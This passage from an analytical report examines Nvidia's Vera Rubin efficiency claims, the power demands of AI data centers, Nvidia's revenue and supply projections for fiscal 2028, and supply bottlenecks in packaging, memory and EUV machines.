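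The speed at which each user receives tokens distorts comparisons between systems the most. A GPU can read a model's parameters once and use them for many users, which saves energy but makes each user wait longer. To serve users faster, it has to handle fewer at a time. Suppose an old system produces 100 units of output at low speed and 2 at high speed, and a new one produces 200 and 40. The new system produces twice as much at low speed and 20 times as much at high speed. Both figures are correct, but an owner who sells mostly slow, cheap tokens only doubles their output.

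In July 2026 CoreWeave reported that its first test of Vera Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200, the first Blackwell rack. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that the GB200 figures were measured with software from 2025, and compared the Rubin results with their own newer tests of Blackwell.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's gain over GB300 with July 2026 software | Rubin's gain over GB200 with 2025 software |
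|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2 times | Under 3 times at low speeds |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 times | About 10 times |
| 200 | About 4 times | About 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | GB200 can't run this fast |

Even the 5.4 figure comes from a comparison that favors Rubin, because GB300 can barely run at 300 tokens per second. The Rubin numbers come from CoreWeave's test of a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. But they may understate what Rubin can do, because its software was new and the test used an old model with short requests, which make little use of Rubin's larger and faster memory.

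Ibarra and colleagues also estimated the hourly cost of owning and running each GPU, including electricity and the building, at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. GB200's tokens still cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about three times as much at 200. So Huang seems to be right that the newest system can pay for itself despite its higher price, at least for an owner choosing what to put in a new building.

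In August 2026, Nvidia claimed a much larger gain, up to 30 times the output of GB300 per megawatt. It used SemiAnalysis's recorded coding sessions, but ran the test itself and published the result before SemiAnalysis reviewed it. The figure applies to one model at 160 tokens per second per user. Long agent sessions should suit Rubin, so its advantage there may well be more than fourfold, but planning a whole site around a 30-fold gain would be a large risk for its owner.

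### Why total power still rises

An efficient system gets more from a fixed site, but the industry keeps adding sites. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power those chips need grows by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year.

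Each quarter's new chips need roughly 80% more electricity than the chips sold in the same quarter a year earlier. Efficiency would have to improve 2.5-fold every year to keep the electricity needed by new chips flat. Even then, total power use would rise unless owners switched off old chips as fast as they added new ones.

This estimate is rough because the 40% trend comes from older chips and a different number format. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gave a figure of roughly 40% in 2026, and data on the largest sites suggest a similar rate. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and computing capacity by about 3.3, which implies that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year.

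Measuring efficiency by useful output instead of raw calculations makes the gains look larger, but doesn't change how much power the chips use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If calculations per watt rose by the same 40% a year, power use would have grown about 1.9-fold and useful output per watt about 2.5-fold.

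Better efficiency may even increase the demand for electricity. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines increased Britain's coal use, because people found more uses for cheaper power. For AI, if efficiency doubles and the price per token halves, power use rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. They have bought far more than that, but models also became much more useful over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from lower prices.

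By late 2025, AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI. GPUs use about 40% of the power in these buildings, so a GPU that did the same work with half the energy would cut a site's power use by about a fifth if nothing else improved. This is why Nvidia also works on the rest of the site. Nvidia says its power-management software lets owners fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power capacity. Owners normally reserve enough power for every GPU to run at full power at the same time, which rarely happens.

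### Chips without powered buildings

New racks also need much more power in one place. A rack of Hopper servers typically draws about 40 kW, a Blackwell rack about 120 to 130 kW and a Vera Rubin rack roughly 200 kW. In March 2025 Huang announced a Rubin Ultra rack of 600 kW. A 600 kW rack can still be more efficient than a 40 kW one, but it needs liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment. A building that takes two or three years to finish may not suit the racks on sale when it opens, so faster chip releases can make it harder to have suitable buildings ready.

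Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in the autumn of 2025 that the company's immediate problem was a shortage of finished buildings close to power, not of chips, and that it could end up with GPUs in storage. "I don't have warm shells to plug into," he said, meaning buildings with power and cooling already connected.

Nadella's remark partly supports Huang, because a company short of power should want the most efficient GPUs it can get. But it also shows that one of Nvidia's largest customers was, for a time, limited by something Nvidia doesn't make. A GPU stored for six months loses half its year as the newest model. That November, Nadella also said he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation, which is a reason to buy more slowly when a better one comes out every year.

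Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center, so owners can afford to pay extra for gas turbines or batteries while they wait for grid power. The growth in capacity since then fits this view, but it doesn't show how many more GPUs owners would have installed with easier access to power.

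### Huang's calls for more power

Huang doesn't claim efficiency is enough. In December 2025 he told a Washington audience that China had twice as much energy as the United States despite its smaller economy, and said this made no sense to him. The same week, he predicted that many companies would run small nuclear reactors beside their data centers within six or seven years. Even if he is right, the reactors would arrive around 2032, four years after Feynman and too late to power the GPUs Nvidia plans to sell before then.

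In the meantime, Nvidia now helps find and finance power. In September 2026 Huang said the company tracked "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world", according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*. *Energy companies whiplashed by Nvidia drama as Jensen Huang returns* (Young, 2026) reports that his personal involvement in deals with energy startups and other partners earned him the nickname "the bank of Huang".

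Huang has been less convincing about who pays for the extra power. Duprey (2026) reported in *Is Jensen Huang Gaslighting You About Your Rising Electric Bill?* that Huang told CBS that AI data centers were lowering people's energy bills, while some homeowners near new sites saw their costs rise by hundreds of percent. Huang's claim can be true where the grid has spare capacity, because a large new customer helps pay for existing power lines. Where the utility has to build new plants and lines, other customers may have to share the cost. In PJM, the largest US grid region, the price paid to power plants for being available rose about ninefold in a 2024 auction, and the region's independent market monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers.

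On December 2, 2026, nine days after his reinstatement, Huang made an unscheduled appearance at Nvidia's developer conference in Washington. According to *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference* (Betz, 2026), he had just answered questions from members of Congress behind closed doors, and he used the appearance to promote new AI infrastructure.

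## Are Nvidia's supply projections realistic?

Nvidia has so far met or beaten its revenue projections, although shortages have lasted longer than the company and TSMC expected in 2024. Nvidia's suppliers can probably support its latest projection of about 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028. It is less certain that every customer can pay, because about a quarter of the sales depend on AI labs that need Nvidia's financial help.

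### Demand, supply and revenue

On the August 2026 earnings call, Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling Nvidia's size in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply (Nvidia, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Customers pay nothing to forecast their demand. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, pointed out that the 70% is instead a claim about supply. Nvidia books revenue only when it delivers, so an unfinished building or a failed loan can still delay a sale after the chips are ready.

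Sources differ on what the $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin business that Huang announced in October 2025 measures and what period it covers. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) described it as orders. Huang later called it "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" in a speech quoted in Stocktwits' *Nvidia Sees At Least $1T In Revenue Through 2027* (2026). *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of the November 2025 call, describes it as revenue from early 2025 to the end of 2026. *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending* (Goldman, 2025) reported it as spending over the next 14 months. That would have been a much bolder claim, since Nvidia had already booked more than $130 billion of data-center revenue that fiscal year.

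### The record so far

| Date | Projection | Scope | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Blackwell short for "several quarters" | Fiscal 2026 | Right, but the wider shortage outlasted fiscal 2026 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Blackwell and Rubin, early 2025 to end of 2026 | Almost certainly met by year-end |
| March 2026 | At least $1 trillion | Same products and start date, to end of 2027 | Ahead of schedule |
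| August 2026 | About 70% growth | All revenue, fiscal 2028 | Raised in November |
| November 2026 | About 75% growth | All revenue, fiscal 2028 | Not yet due |

Huang sounded more confident than Kress about Blackwell in 2024. He said demand for Hopper had jumped, but that with Blackwell "we've had plenty of visibility". Zuhair took this to mean that customers would not face long queues (*NVIDIA Blackwell AI GPUs Won’t Face Order Backlogs, Supply Chain Drastically Improved*). Customers did face long queues, but Huang had only said that Nvidia could see the demand coming.

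The $500 billion is easier to check. The nearest published measure is data-center revenue, which also includes Hopper and other older products.

| Period | Data-center revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $193.7 billion | $194 billion |
| Quarter ending April 2026 | About $75 billion | $269 billion |
| Quarter ending July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $358 billion |
| Quarter ending October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $466 billion |
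| Quarter ending January 2027 (guidance) | About $121 billion | $587 billion |

The last row assumes that data centers bring in 93% of the $130 billion Nvidia has forecast, the same share as in the October quarter. About two-thirds of the forecast quarter falls before the end of December, so the total would be roughly $548 billion on December 31. Huang's projection would fail only if older products made up more than $48 billion of this total, which is unlikely because Blackwell already dominated sales in 2025.

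In March 2026 Huang raised the figure to at least $1 trillion through 2027. *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show* (Oreskovic, 2026) points out that both figures on Huang's chart started in 2025, so Huang had added $500 billion, not $1 trillion. The new total now looks low, because sales of data-center products from early 2025 to the end of 2027 would come to about $1.2 trillion if revenue grows 75% in fiscal 2028. On the August call, the analyst Stacy Rasgon reached a similar estimate, calculating that 70% growth added about $200 billion to the earlier outlook.

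### What 75% growth would take

Fiscal 2027 revenue consists of three reported quarters and one forecast:

$81.6 billion + $96.2 billion + $115.8 billion + $130 billion = $423.6 billion.

Growth of 75% gives $741 billion, and growth of 100% gives $847 billion. The $106 billion difference is the demand Nvidia would leave unmet if its customers' forecasts were accurate. In September, Martin calculated a similar gap of more than $100 billion, using the 70% figure and a smaller base.

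The August projection had already surprised investors. It implied revenue of nearly $700 billion, while analysts had expected about $570 billion (Morningstar, *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*). In November, Kress raised the growth rate to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Expected sales rose by about $42 billion, half from the higher rate and half from the larger fiscal 2027 base. She repeated the 75% on December 1, after Huang's return (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says growth plans 'completely still intact'*).

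The target is slightly harder to reach because fiscal 2027 has an extra week. Average weekly sales would have to rise 78%. Revenue would have to grow about 18% every quarter from the January quarter's forecast, adjusted to 13 weeks, and reach roughly $234 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028. Revenue grew 18% and 20% in the two most recent quarters, but the forecast for the January quarter implies weekly sales only 4% higher than in the October quarter.

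Nvidia tends to forecast low, however. It expected revenue of $65 billion for the quarter ending January 2026 and booked $68.1 billion. It expected $91 billion for the July quarter and booked $96.2 billion, then expected $108 billion for October and booked $115.8 billion. Revenue beat the forecast by 5% to 7% each time, so Nvidia is probably being cautious about its supply.

Increasing revenue by 75% also doesn't require 75% more chips. Kress said price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, and that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center rises from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. If Nvidia sold only Blackwell one year and only Vera Rubin the next, 75% more revenue would take about 9% more gigawatts (1.75 ÷ 1.6). The real increase in gigawatts has to be larger, because Rubin is already on sale and some customers won't buy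 the full set of processors and networking. A gigawatt of Rubin may also need more memory and packaging than one of Blackwell.

Independent forecasts of output are consistent with this. *Global Data Center AI Chip Packaging*, from the research arm of the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, forecasts that shipments of AI accelerator dies will grow 40% a year from 2024 to 2030. An analyst quoted in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* expects packaging for these chips to grow 45.5% a year over the same period. At these rates, die shipments would grow about 7.5-fold and packaging about 9.5-fold in six years. If Nvidia's die supply grew 40% in fiscal 2028, the company would need 25% more revenue per die for its revenue to grow 75%, which seems possible with a new product and higher prices.

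Nvidia's contracts also support the projection. At a gross margin of 75%, sales of $741 billion would cost about $185 billion to produce, so the $390 billion of supply commitments would cover 2.1 years of such costs. But in August Nvidia forecast a margin of only 72% to 73% for fiscal 2028, which would raise the costs to about $204 billion and reduce the coverage to 1.9 years. Kress said that the commitments are largest in the first three years and that they gave Nvidia confidence in its growth. Even if the commitments are large enough in total, Nvidia could still run short of a single part.

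### What could go wrong

Suppliers may not expand as fast as Nvidia asks. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that chip suppliers had lived through too many booms and busts to believe the largest forecasts. They kept telling his firm that its forecasts were too high, and when the forecasts proved right, they said the same about the next year's. Huang says suppliers build for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they make. He told investors in August that he had given suppliers the same account of next year's needs. Nvidia's higher growth forecast in November suggests that it had found some more supply, or at least better prices. Any extra output found in under three months must have come from existing factories.

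Some of the demand may be counted twice. Richard Rudometkin, who sells Nvidia systems at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that some manufacturers quoted 12 to 16 weeks for a machine, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. This gap gives buyers a reason to order from two sellers and cancel the slower order. Nvidia also fills orders mainly by date, which gives customers another reason to order early and order extra.

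Kress said customers were fully using Nvidia's GPUs in every cloud it serves. That is good evidence that customers need the GPUs they have, but not that they will need all the ones they have ordered. Large contracts with named customers are more convincing evidence of future demand. Amazon's cloud business agreed to install another 2 million GPUs by the middle of 2028.

Customers' budgets matter more. Kress said the five largest cloud companies would raise capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. To grow 75%, Nvidia must take a larger share of those budgets or grow faster elsewhere. The second is possible, since its sales to smaller clouds, businesses and governments rose 138% in the year to July 2026. On December 1, Kress said there was no data showing that the big cloud companies' AI spending would peak in 2027 or 2028, according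 to Sina's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026).

AI labs are the weak point in Nvidia's projections. Kress acknowledged in August that they were growing faster than their finances could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and was working with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside lenders and investors. Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business the next year. Critics call this arrangement circular financing because Nvidia helps its customers pay for its own products. Kress disagreed, saying that the labs' demand was real and that if one of them failed, Nvidia could redeploy the computing equipment to others.

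If one lab failed, customers in the queue could probably take its chips. But if all the labs that depend on Nvidia's support stopped buying, about $185 billion of demand would disappear (a quarter of $741 billion). Nvidia expects to leave about $106 billion of demand unmet, so the shortage would become a surplus of about $79 billion, even if every other customer's forecast were accurate.

Nvidia has a further $102 billion in cloud-provider agreements and data-center leases, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). These costs would also continue in a downturn. A shortage of powered buildings, which Microsoft's Nadella described in 2025, delays Nvidia's sales more often than it cancels them, so it is less dangerous for the company than a shortage of money.

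### When commitments become losses

Nvidia has misjudged demand before. In the quarter ending July 2022, sales of gaming GPUs dropped sharply and the company took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for surplus stock and parts it had agreed to buy. Revenue that quarter was $6.7 billion, and gross margin fell to 43.5%. Government policy can also leave Nvidia with stock it can't sell. Its inventory provisions reached $3.6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, four times the year-earlier figure, according to Game Industry Library (2025). The main cause was a new US export rule that stopped sales of the H20, a GPU made for China.

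Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, compares Nvidia with Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment in the dot-com boom. In his November 2025 newsletter essay, *The Cardinal Sign of a Bubble*, he argued that bubbles end when companies have built far more than customers need, and that Nvidia is now at the center, as Cisco was then. Cisco had ordered parts well ahead during a shortage, while some customers placed duplicate orders. In early 2001 its quarterly revenue fell about 30%, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

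Nvidia's quarterly revenue has doubled since Burry's essay, which counts against predictions of an early fall. But Nvidia could still follow Cisco, whose sales were growing by more than 50% a year shortly before they dropped. Nvidia has a clear advantage over many dot-com companies because much of its revenue comes from large, profitable cloud businesses. Still, its commitments are now very large even for a company of its size. If revenue stopped growing at $424 billion, the commitments would cover more than three years of production costs. If revenue halved, they would cover nearly seven years.

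If Nvidia could not use or resell a tenth of what it has promised to buy, it would lose $39 billion, about half of the $77.5 billion operating profit it reported for the October quarter. Nvidia could easily survive that. The larger danger for investors is that the loss would come when sales were already falling.

### How long do bottlenecks last?

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that no shortage of chip parts lasts longer than two or three years, because suppliers rush to fix it once they see the demand. He gave CoWoS as an example, saying that the industry had doubled capacity several times and that people no longer talked about it much. He worried more about energy, which takes longer to expand.

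The history of packaging mostly supports him. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, when packaging was the main bottleneck. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded during 2025, about two years after TSMC first described it. But the research firm TrendForce found that the CoWoS shortage had persisted and spread to equipment and materials, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*.

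Memory is a harder test of Nvidia's projections. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck in 2025 and expected the shortage to last through 2027, or about three years. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in the four companies' spending on chip components between 2024 and 2025.

Memory makers' own forecasts have lagged behind demand. In August 2025, SK Hynix predicted that the HBM market would grow about 30% a year until 2030. That December, Micron forecast that the market would reach about $100 billion in 2028, two years earlier than the company had previously expected. By July 2026, Nvidia's memory commitments alone were well above $100 billion, although they cover several years and include other kinds of memory.

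Wafers may be the next constraint. Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but this source is running out. Dwarkesh Patel cited SemiAnalysis estimates that AI would use 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which is used to make Rubin, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase would give AI chips 43% more wafers without any new factories, but going from 86% to 100% would add only 16%.

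Dylan Patel expects the limit in 2028 or 2029 to be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. He estimates that it can build about 70 a year now and slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. His calculation goes as follows:

- One gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer chips and 170,000 wafers of memory.
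- Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. With the other wafers, a gigawatt needs about 2 million passes.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.
- The world should have about 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing but AI chips.

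This limit shouldn't prevent 75% growth in fiscal 2028. At $40 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's data-center sales that year would equal about 17 gigawatts, which would take about 60 machines to produce. But if its output then doubled every year, Nvidia would need about 480 of the world's 700 machines in 2030, and more than all of them a year later.

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that EUV machines were easy to scale within two or three years, and that ASML would build enough once TSMC was convinced of the demand. But Dylan Patel says ASML's suppliers, such as the lens maker Zeiss, haven't tried to expand that much and would take a long time to do so. The costs support Huang's view, since the 3.5 machines needed to make chips for a gigawatt data center cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to buy EUV machines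 for SK Hynix. Still, training specialists and building lens factories takes time even with enough money, so Dylan Patel's slower timetable seems more likely for EUV.

### Will there be too much memory by 2029?

On October 22, 2026, Huang told CNBC that he did not expect memory supply to exceed demand by 2029. But memory makers' shares had fallen over the previous week, partly because a South Korean newspaper column cited two experts who feared that new factories would flood the market by 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Does Not Expect Memory Supply to Outrun Demand by 2029* (2026). Investors also worried about competition from the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Prices of DRAM, the type of memory chip used in HBM, will peak in 2028 and halve by 2030, according to a forecast summarized in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2026).

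Huang's view of memory fits poorly with his claim that bottlenecks pass in two or three years. HBM has been scarce since 2025, so by that rule, supply should catch up by about 2028. Both statements can be true if supply meets demand without exceeding it, but memory makers have rarely managed that. They tend to build many factories when prices are high, and these open at about the same time.

Huang also has a reason to reassure memory makers. If they fear a surplus, they will build less, and Nvidia will have fewer chips to sell. If they believe him and build too much, they will bear most of the loss, while Nvidia can buy memory more cheaply later.

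Nvidia's long-term contracts could reverse part of that advantage. If it still had to buy $40 billion of memory at fixed prices when the market price halved, it would pay $20 billion more than a rival buying the same chips at the new price. Nvidia has not published the pricing terms, so outsiders can't tell how this risk is divided between Nvidia and its memory suppliers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.
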